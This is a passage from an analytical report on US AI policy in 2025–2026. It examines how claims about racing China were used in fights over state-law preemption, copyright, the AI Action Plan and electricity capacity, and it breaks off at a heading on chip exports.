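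The number of state bills is much weaker evidence, because most bills never become law. By the summer of 2025, legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills, and states had adopted or enacted just over 75 of them, according to *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (2025). Many bills also have little to do with building models. TechCrunch's *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* describes measures on the use of AI in hiring, housing, credit, health care and elections. A rule on how landlords screen tenants could slow the adoption of AI, which matters if the contest is over who uses AI most, but it does not delay the training of a frontier model.

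OpenAI asked for companies that volunteered to work with the Commerce Department on testing and security to get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. This request was fairly narrow, but Congress was soon considering a much broader proposal.

### The hearing of May 2025

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas opened a hearing on 8 May by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He cited Europe as evidence that regulation decides such races. The American and European economies had been about the same size in 1993, he said, but the American one was now more than 50 percent larger, and EU companies received only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups.

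These statistics concern a different rival, and regulation is only one possible cause. Cruz himself gave shale oil and gas as one of the two main reasons the American economy grew faster. He also cited a "10-year Internet tax moratorium" from 1998 as a precedent for restricting the states. Congress actually enacted a three-year moratorium and later extended it.

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming came closest to quantifying the claim when she said the lead over China was "shrinking to about only 6 months" and asked Sam Altman how a patchwork of state rules would affect it. Altman said it would be "quite bad". He found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", which he said would "slow us down", but he did not say by how much. None of the other witnesses disagreed when Lummis asked. Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave gave the most concrete reason, that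 a company might build an expensive data center and then find that the state's rules prevented its full use.

The same witnesses had other priorities, though. When Senator Tim Sheehy asked each of them for five words on what they needed from the government to win, they mentioned electricians, AI education, easier construction and supply chains. Altman's "sensible policy" was the closest any answer came to mentioning state laws. Altman later said that if the country didn't get infrastructure right, he doubted anything else would help. He also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". These witnesses wanted preemption, but their testimony suggests that state laws were a secondary danger.

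### The ten-year moratorium

Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans changed the clause into a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the provision was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

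Supporters of the moratorium made China central to their case. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation told StateScoop that the United States was in a race with countries pursuing "coordinated national strategies to dominate AI" and should not "shackle" its companies with conflicting state rules. Representative Jay Obernolte of California argued instead that the moratorium would mainly help small companies, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. His argument seems sounder to me, because a startup has to read the same fifty laws as Microsoft with far fewer lawyers, and this is true whether or not China is catching up.

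The opposition included much of the president's party. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists among the opponents legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Obsolete also lists the House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Several of these opponents were China hawks. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut off nearly all trade and research in AI with China, yet he opposed the moratorium. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who had been warning about the Chinese Communist Party for years. His ally Mike Davis said the moratorium would give large technology companies "the green light to censor conservatives", according to Axios (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee told Axios that states should be free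 to protect their citizens until there was a national standard.

One person quoted in the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) said, "I think everyone in the conservative movement agrees we need to beat China", but added that conservatives had "different prescriptions for doing so". Someone can accept that China is close behind, wants to lead and would misuse a lead, and still doubt that a Tennessee law against faking singers' voices would affect which country leads.

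Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for such laws, but Blackburn withdrew her support. In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. Cruz voted to remove it too, so the count overstates how many senators disliked the idea. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz listed China among those who "hated the moratorium", but quotes no evidence from him for this.

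Senator Maria Cantwell, who had sponsored the winning amendment with Blackburn, also appealed to American leadership. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said the result would let Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

### The order of December 2025 and the drafts of 2026

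The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the revolt within the majority party might deter lawmakers from reviving the proposal soon. But less than five months later, in November 2025, House Republican leaders were looking for another bill that could carry it, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump supported them with the plainest version so far of the claim that state laws would hand China the lead. He wrote on social media that the country needed one federal standard and warned, without giving evidence, "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race."

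That attempt also failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and says American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

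The order's example of a harmful law was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Those uses have little bearing on whether an American or a Chinese laboratory trains the better model.

A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its letter that preemption "will require an act of Congress". Later that December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California had enacted a similar law, SB 53, in September.

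Later proposals in Congress would displace state laws for less time and offered more in return. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft that would displace state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

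By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In May 2025, Altman had told Cruz that a government approval process would be "disastrous" for the race.

The Senate draft separates two arguments against state laws that the slogan about China had combined. One is that the laws conflict, which a single strict federal law would solve. The other is that any rule slows American developers, in which case a strict federal law could be worse than several mild state ones, because developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state.

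### How many months a state law would cost

Lummis gave a figure for the length of the American lead, but nobody in the statements quoted above estimated how much state laws would shorten it.

If both countries otherwise moved at the same pace, state laws would have to slow American developers by 5 percent throughout the ten years that the moratorium was meant to last to erase a six-month lead. Erasing it within the three years of the Obernolte and Trahan draft would require a slowdown of about 17 percent.

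In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, which usually favors light regulation, asked several language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act in the first year. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, and the highest is less than a year and a half of one person's time. If all fifty states passed laws as demanding, and no work done for one counted towards another, the high estimate would come to about 140,000 hours, or 70 full-time employees. That would be noticeable at a company with thousands of staff, but far from a 5 percent slowdown. It would cripple a startup with 20 employees, but laws like the RAISE Act exempt small developers.

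These estimates are rough and omit what could be the largest costs. A company might delay a model for weeks while its lawyers argued over an unclear clause, or never release it. A court could also award damages, which a count of paperwork hours would not include. Anyone defending the cost claim would need to show delays of this kind.

In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the parent of Castro's center, produced a higher estimate for privacy law, calculating that fifty different state laws could cost businesses outside each state more than $1 trillion over ten years. About twenty states have since passed such laws. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, called the result "not ideal" but "manageable" because the laws share most of their concepts, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. He expected a patchwork of rules on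 frontier AI to be "really damaging", since states might not converge in the same way. That fear is reasonable, but the two best-known state laws on frontier models have so far converged, because New York's governor had the RAISE Act amended to bring it close to SB 53.

TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether it could name any current state law that had hindered its technology or delayed its models. It put similar questions to Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, which had not answered when the article appeared. There were few state laws to name in 2025. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, offers a slightly better test of whether such laws threaten the American lead. Since then, the lead has ranged from about two to eight months, depending on the index and the date, and the main dispute about its size has been over Chinese copying rather than California's rules. But SB 53 is a mild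 law, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a harsher one.

### China's own rules

If regulation decided the race, China should be well behind, because its rules for chatbots are strict. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in 2024 that Chinese companies had to pass a government security review before releasing a chatbot and were responsible for whatever it wrote. They also had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and a long list of questions for the chatbot to refuse. The commission thought these rules might hold Chinese models back. It quoted Xu Chenggang, a Stanford economist, who said that if a developer's algorithms face restrictions everywhere, "of course its ability will be restricted".

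No American state requires anything comparable to China's rules, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier. This is good evidence against the strong claim that a heavily regulated industry cannot compete. But Chinese companies might have been even closer without the rules.

The usual reply is that China enforces its rules selectively. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has argued that Chinese regulators are strict about political content but otherwise lenient towards AI companies, because they want the industry to grow. Regulators had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. The rules also apply mainly to chatbots offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train and test a model for months before the rules affect it. American companies may have to comply with the laws of fifty states, while Chinese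 companies deal with one national regulator.

This reply has some force, but it also weakens OpenAI's argument. If enforcement matters more than the text of the rules, then a count of bills, most of which no one will ever enforce, is a poor measure of the American burden. Selective enforcement is also unpredictable, and investors may prefer fifty published laws to one official who can change his mind. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was to begin, and the crackdown that followed cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion.

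### "The race for AI is effectively over"

OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese companies have "unfettered" use of data while American companies lose the protection of fair use.

Fair use is the American doctrine that lets people copy copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In March 2025 dozens of lawsuits were pending over whether the doctrine covers training AI models, and OpenAI was a defendant in several.

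The argument is that Chinese developers will train on whatever data they like, while American developers who lose in court will not be able to, and that this difference in data will decide who builds the better models.

OpenAI inferred from the Chinese state's support for industry that Chinese companies freely use copyrighted works, although it could have cited direct evidence about one of them. In a 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that reads images, DeepSeek reported using about 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library.

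Chinese law is stricter on paper. The rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require developers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and China's copyright statute has no general exception for training AI. Chinese courts have begun to hold AI services liable, mostly for what their models produce. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its image generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court declined to order changes to the training data because the company had used someone else's model. In another Ultraman case, a court in Hangzhou treated training more leniently than output. "Unfettered" is therefore wrong as a description of the law, though it may be fairly close to what happens in practice, because the penalties have been tiny.

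American practice was similar. Court records show that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and that Meta also used pirate libraries. OpenAI wrote that China "already likely has access to all the same data" as American laboratories. The two sides therefore had roughly equal access to data in 2025, and OpenAI was warning that adverse rulings might change that.

In the second step, OpenAI treated losing fair use as losing the data, but a company that cannot copy a book for free can still pay for it. OpenAI was already paying for news, including through a 2024 deal with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Its argument therefore depends on whether licenses for enough material would be affordable and quick to arrange. They clearly can be for large news archives, but nobody has a practical way to license millions of web pages by unknown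 authors, and this is the strongest part of OpenAI's case. OpenAI also complained that strict rules would give creators little protection because Chinese companies would copy their work anyway. This argument is weaker, since authors would still gain whatever American companies paid them.

### The authors' answer and the courts

More than 400 actors, directors and musicians wrote to OSTP in March 2025 that AI leadership "must not come at the expense of our essential creative industries". They said that arts and entertainment supported 2.3 million American jobs, and that the country's films and music are a source of its influence abroad. The point about influence deserves some weight if the race is partly about whose values spread around the world, as OpenAI's letter implied. In July 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training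 on their work without consent.

Trump sided with the developers. At the launch of the Action Plan that month, he said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every article and book, and that China was not doing so.

By then two federal judges in San Francisco had ruled on the training of language models. On 23 June, in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but held that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

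Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing books. He also rejected the idea that rulings for authors would stop the technology. If the works are as necessary as the companies say, he wrote, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders".

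Both rulings left American companies free to go on training, so neither tested the situation that OpenAI feared. As a rough guide to scale, if Anthropic had paid the settlement's $3,000 for each of the seven million copies, it would have owed $21 billion. That would ruin most startups, but it is about 3 percent of what four large American companies planned to spend in 2026, mostly on data centers. The settlement was over pirated copies, and ordinary licenses might cost more or less. Still, the figure suggests that the largest developers could lose on fair use and keep competing with China, though smaller American developers might not.

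An American company could also train its models abroad. Japan has allowed developers to copy works for data analysis in most cases since 2019. It is unclear whether American courts would let a company sell the resulting model at home, but the option makes it harder to defend the claim that the race would be "effectively over."

### Campaign money

In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It reported raising $125 million by the end of the year, about seventy times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

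The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its leaders said that laws like his would slow American progress and "open the door for China", but they did not estimate the delay. The RAISE Act would have applied to any large developer that offered its models in New York, wherever the developer was based.

The advertisements voters saw were often about something else. A group affiliated with the committee attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which sells software to the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's donors, co-founded Palantir. Presumably the strategists thought Democrats in Manhattan cared more about immigration raids than about China's position in AI.

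China featured more in the policy advertising. In November 2025, Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the committee, announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI law. Wired later reported that the nonprofit was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections.

Funders on the other side also invoked China. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes preemption without strong federal rules. The group's early advertisements supported Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wanted tighter limits on American chip sales to China.

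## What the AI Action Plan says about China, July 2025

Four months after the companies sent OSTP the proposals it had requested for the plan, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It begins by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The two-page introduction, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, names no rival in that race. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published the same day as the plan, described a policy for supremacy "in the race with China".

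### Where China appears

The words "China" and "Chinese" appear five times in the 23 pages of the plan's body, and once more in the table of contents, which repeats a heading:

- **Page 4, twice.** CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, should test models "from the People's Republic of China" for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".
- **Page 14.** The White House wrote that America's energy capacity had "stagnated" for half a century, whereas China had "rapidly built out their grid".
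- **Page 20.** A heading reads "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".
- **Page 20, under that heading.** Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

The sentence about Chinese companies is the closest the White House came to a claim about intent, and it gave no example. It could have cited a 2019 Financial Times report that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The claim therefore has a basis, but it concerns what some companies want from a standards body, which is much narrower than a plan to dominate AI.

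Five is an undercount if indirect references to China are included. The White House used "adversary" and related words for foreign powers about 15 times, and also wrote of "rivals" and "competitors". The Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries also includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but of those countries only China has models near the frontier, so most of these passages must be mainly about China.

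Claims about "adversaries" are harder to check than claims about China. On page 8 of the plan, for example, the White House wrote that other countries, "including our adversaries", had "raced ahead of us in amassing vast troves of scientific data", but it named no country, field or dataset.

### Who is ahead, according to the White House

The AI Action Plan calls America "the global leader on data center construction, computing hardware performance, and models". Because America leads, it says, the dangers found in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have "in the near future". That phrase implies a short lag, but the plan does not estimate how long. It does not mention DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed Washington six months earlier, or any other Chinese developer.

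None of the plan's 30 footnotes supports a claim about China. Nearly all cite American laws, presidential orders and agency documents. The plan therefore cites no source for its claim that the United States leads in AI models, though Epoch AI's data show that the claim was correct.

The plan's introduction is unclear about whether the United States is racing to gain dominance or to keep it. The first sentence is about achieving dominance, but a few lines later the introduction cites Trump's January 2025 order, which calls on America to "retain" it. A country that already leads needs to know how fast its rival is gaining, and the plan does not measure this.

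The AI Action Plan's main claim about the stakes is that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap wide economic and military benefits. The plan offers no support for this claim either. The part about standards is doubtful as a general rule, since the European Union's data protection law has shaped legislation around the world even though Europe's technology industry does not match America's.

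The White House ordered work that could fill some of these gaps. It told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI. Several agencies were to gather intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects", which might provide some evidence of intent. CAISI was to assess the spread of foreign AI, "the state of international AI competition" and the abilities of American and adversary systems, and its tests would provide evidence of capability.

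### Whether a list of actions needs an argument

One defense of the plan is that it was meant to give officials a list of tasks, not to prove anything, and they don't need an explanation of Chinese chipmaking to carry out those tasks. The law firm McDermott calls the plan a set of nonbinding policy goals in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as a document for the government more than for companies.

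Much of the plan has a good defense that does not depend on China. The United States may need more electricians whatever China does, and it may also need the plan's requirement that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

The defense is weaker where the race is the reason for accepting a harm. The White House wrote that American companies must be free of red tape "to maintain global leadership", and it wanted agencies to consider withholding AI funds from states with strict rules. If those rules protect people, somebody has to show that the gain in the race is worth the lost protection. The White House did give reasons elsewhere in the plan, explaining, for instance, that open-weight models help startups, businesses with sensitive data and academic researchers.

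### The speech and the orders

Trump named China more freely when he launched the plan that afternoon. In his remarks on copyright, reproduced in IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI*, he said that "we're leading China very substantially in AI". OpenAI had claimed nearly the opposite in March, that the lead was small and narrowing. Trump gave no evidence for his claim. He made a similar one the following January, which Tuquero (2026) rated half true in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, because experts put the lead at a few months.

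A large lead also weakens the case for urgency. If America were as far ahead as Trump said, it could pay authors or comply with a few state laws without falling behind.

Trump said that the Biden administration's export restrictions "drove even our friends into the arms of China", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025). He did not say which friends he meant. He also promised that American children would not live on a planet run by the algorithms of adversaries. Moments later, he said that the United States was getting along very well with China and that he had a lot of respect for President Xi, according to Speak AI's *Winning the AI Race Part 5*.

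Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025) summarizes the three orders Trump signed, which dealt with permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and political bias in the models that the government buys. The opening of the export order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gives "our continued technological dominance" as an aim and offers no evidence about Chinese exports. The White House's press release (2025) quoted Rubio as saying that winning the race was "non-negotiable".

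Trump's most specific claim about China in the speech was that the country had added 11 times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States in Biden's last year. He promised to add "at least as much electric capacity as China".

### The electricity comparison

The plan's only direct comparison between the United States and China is also about electricity. Checking it requires two measures. Capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most that power plants can produce at one moment. Generation, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is what they produce over a year.

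| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4,430 TWh | 9,716 TWh (narrower count) |
| Electricity used, 2025 | – | 10,368 TWh |
| Capacity added, 2024 | 51 GW | 429 GW |
| Capacity added, 2025 | 53 GW | about 540 GW |

The White House's claim about America is wrong because it dates the stagnation to the 1970s. Peterson (2026) reports in *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* that the country generated about 1,900 TWh in 1975 and more than twice that in 2025. Peterson also describes a long flat stretch from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. The White House could accurately have said that generation had stagnated since the mid-2000s, which would have been nearly as alarming.

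The claim about China is right. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports that use grew by 5 percent in 2025. Sxcoal's *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* (2026) gives the Chinese statistics bureau's figure for generation. That figure is lower than the one for use, even though China imports very little power, probably because the bureau leaves out small producers such as rooftop solar panels. By either figure, China has more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

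China's lead in new capacity is much larger. It had 3,890 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, up 16.1 percent, or about 540 GW, in a year, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53 GW that year, its most since 2002, according to the Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). China therefore added about ten times as much as the United States in 2025, compared with a little over eight times as much in 2024, by the figures in the table. Trump's "11 times" for 2024 was somewhat high, unless he left out American batteries, which store power but don't generate it.

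The gap in new power capacity between China and the United States widened in the year that Trump promised to close it. American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, which would be a national record but less than a sixth of what China added in 2025.

But capacity exaggerates the difference, because most of China's new plants depend on the weather. Solar panels and wind turbines made up 434 GW of the 2025 additions. They accounted for 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of the year but only 22 percent of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar produced about a third as much as a gigawatt of everything else, partly because many of the panels had not run for a full year. The law firm Foley makes the same point about American solar and gas plants.

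Growth in actual electricity gives a more useful ratio, about four to one. China's use rose by about 490 TWh in 2025, and American generation rose by about 120 TWh. That is still a big Chinese advantage, but China also needs more power because it has four times as many people and far more heavy industry.

### OpenAI's "electron gap"

In October 2025, OpenAI used the comparison to ask for money. Its chief lobbyist warned of an "electron gap" in a letter to Kratsios and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year (Lehane, 2025). This gap was real, unlike the "compute gap" he had warned of a year earlier.

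Lehane used the capacity figures for 2024, 429 GW against 51 GW, and did not mention that a Chinese gigawatt produces less electricity on average than an American one because so much of it is solar. He also wrote that China accounted for more than half of the world's growth and the United States for "just 51 GW, or 12%". The 12 percent is the American figure as a share of China's, although the sentence reads as if it were a share of the world's.

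The target makes more sense as an estimate of what America needs, because 100 GW is less than a quarter of what China added in 2024 and would not close the gap. According to the letter, it would cover ordinary demand, the replacement of old plants and the growth of AI. These needs don't depend on how many solar panels China installs.

OpenAI wanted wider tax credits for chip suppliers, grid equipment and AI data centers, federal grants and loans for manufacturers, and a national reserve of copper, aluminum and rare earths. The company was planning nearly seven gigawatts of its own data centers. It would have gained from almost every proposal, as would other large users of electricity. Lehane repeated the claim that China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, again without citing the Chinese plan that supports it.

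### Whether power has held back American AI

Difficulty getting electricity has delayed American data centers. Lehane reported waits of more than two years for critical equipment and cited a power line in the Midwest that took 13 years to complete. In the fall of 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that his company's problem was no longer a shortage of chips but a shortage of powered buildings to put them in. Nadella's statement is stronger evidence of an electricity constraint than a comparison with China, because it shows what an American company would have done with more electricity.

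Companies have partly got around the problem by building their own power plants. When a newspaper reported in December 2025 that China had more than double America's generating capacity, Trump called the story "WRONG" and said that every big AI plant would have its own supply, according to Fox News. The newspaper was right about capacity. By Lehane's account, 429 GW was more than a third of the American grid, so China's total of 3,890 GW is at least three times as large as America's. Trump's point about private plants is a fair one about whether AI companies can get enough power, but it doesn't contradict the newspaper's comparison.

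The AI industry probably needs less energy than he thinks. In July 2026 he said the industry required more energy than the country now produces. PolitiFact found that the expected increase was significant but far less than a doubling.

The United States still led in models in December 2026, despite the electricity shortage. China had plenty of electricity throughout but remained behind, mainly because it lacked chips. Electricity could still decide which country leads later. A data center that misses its connection date in 2026 affects the models of 2027 or later, and if Chinese factories learn to make good AI chips in large numbers, China could plug them in faster than the United States.

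The administration's energy policy counts against its use of this argument, because a government that wanted to match China's pace soon would have encouraged the sources China was building. In the plan, the administration favored geothermal, nuclear and "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on at will, and did not mention solar or wind. Yet solar, wind and batteries made up 93 percent of the capacity that American developers planned for 2026. *Trump Lies About “Unleashing All Forms of Energy” to Power AI*, from the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, accuses Trump of decimating the quickest sources to build. Gas made up only 6.3 GW of the plans for 2026, and new reactors take many years, though there is a case for both because data centers run through the night.

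### Which requests the White House adopted

The developers' requests from March had mixed success in July:

| Request | Made by | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Changed: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funds |
| The right to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Absent |
| Freer chip exports to friendly countries | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google | Adopted: packages of American AI for any country that joins an American-led alliance |
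| Stronger action against chip smuggling | Anthropic | Adopted: location checks on chips and more monitoring abroad |
| Export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | Anthropic | Absent |
| Government testing of foreign and domestic models | Anthropic | Adopted |
| Freedom to release open models | Meta | Adopted: the choice belongs to the developer |
| No Chinese equipment in friendly countries' data centers | OpenAI | Changed: no adversary equipment in American ones |
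| Tax credits, loans and purchase commitments for data centers | OpenAI | Mostly absent: faster permits and federal land instead |
| 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Changed: measures to expand the grid, with no target |
| Easier review of doubtful patents | Google | Absent |

The plan's most striking omission is copyright. OpenAI had written that without access to copyrighted data the race was "effectively over". Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) pointed out that the plan mentions intellectual property only once, as something to protect from security threats. In a speech a few hours after the plan's release, Trump took the developers' side in what appeared to be unscripted remarks. The speech did not change the law, and the courts continued to decide the question.

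The White House took a milder position on state laws than the companies had asked for. It wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium three weeks earlier probably explains this wording better than any submission does. Trump returned to asking for a single federal standard in the speech.

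The White House also adopted an idea that critics of the industry had pressed. The AI Action Plan said that slow adoption was now the main obstacle to using AI, and listed "distrust", a lack of clear standards and complex regulation among the causes. New America had made a similar point about trust to OSTP.

### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

The Associated Press's *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) described the plan as leaning heavily on Silicon Valley's ideas. The table shows that the plan contains several of these ideas, but this doesn't establish that they came from the submissions.

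The administration held many of these views first. In January, Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to AI. Vice President Vance attacked "onerous regulation" in a February speech in Paris, which the plan quotes. OSTP then asked the public how to avoid burdensome requirements, and officials indicated that beating China was a priority. Companies that raised regulation and China in their replies may have been following the government's lead.

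Any plan would also have matched some of the proposals, because there were so many. The Institute for Progress had found thousands of recommendations in a small fraction of the replies. Counting only the matches would make almost every organization look influential.

Better evidence of a submission's influence on the plan would be an unusual idea that officials had not mentioned before March and that one submission described in detail. The plan contains at least one possible example, a proposal for spot and forward markets in computing power, like those for oil or wheat. Drafts and meeting records would be better still. OSTP made it harder to trace ideas to their sources by reserving the right to reuse submissions without attribution.

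People in the industry may also have influenced the plan through personal access to officials, which doesn't require a public submission. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the White House, and he co-hosts the All-In podcast, which helped stage the launch. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025), lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Jacob Helberg among the people Trump mentioned.

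### Reception

Business groups liked the plan. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, praised its "clear" mission to win the AI race, in a statement collected by the White House and archived by The American Presidency Project. The chip designer Arm welcomed the support for data centers and exports, and the Business Roundtable welcomed the promise of faster permits. Anthropic approved of the measures on testing and infrastructure and noted that the plan overlapped with its own proposals, but it wanted stricter chip controls and a requirement that developers publish their safety practices.

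Dozens of labor, consumer and environmental groups called instead for a "People's AI Action Plan". Goldman (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that ethics and safety had been left behind.

That criticism is fair if safety means rules for developers, because the plan imposes almost none, but it is less fair to the plan's proposals for research and testing. The White House admitted that experts often cannot explain why a model produces a given output, and it ordered research on understanding and controlling such systems. It also wanted tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. Officials justified some of this work by saying that the armed forces can't rely on unpredictable software when lives are at stake, so the wish to stay ahead supported safety research in this case.

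### What agencies had done by late 2026

Agencies quickly began carrying out the parts of the plan that needed no new law. The day after the launch, the Department of Energy chose four federal sites for AI data centers and power plants. In August 2025 the General Services Administration opened a platform where agencies can try several companies' models, and in September OSTP asked the public which federal rules were hindering AI. The Commerce Department began setting up the export program in October.

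CAISI has done the most to supply the evidence about China that the plan lacked. Within ten weeks of the plan's launch, it tested DeepSeek's models and found that they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. Its later tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai produced estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, which the plan did not include.

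Other goals have not been met. Trump included the threat to withhold funds from states in his December 2025 order, but Congress had still not passed the single standard he wanted. The White House had called for "leading open models founded on American values", but a year and a half later the best open-weight model was Chinese. In March 2026, Trump brought technology companies to the White House to discuss a pledge to protect households from higher electricity bills. He said there that the United States was far ahead of China in AI, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*.

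The White House ordered intelligence on foreign AI projects. This is the part of the Action Plan most likely to bear on China's intentions, but agencies would normally keep such intelligence secret. The plan set no deadline for reporting to Congress, though the China AI Power Report Act, a Senate bill from August 2026, would set one.

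## Selling chips to China as a way to win, 2025 to 2026

The White House's Action Plan called for denying America's adversaries advanced AI computing power. Nine days before its publication, Nvidia announced that the administration would let it resume selling the H20, an AI chip, to China. Officials defended both policies as ways to beat China. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, argued that the United States would win by selling chips to China, while Anthropic argued that withholding them was the way to win.

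### From the worldwide caps to the H200

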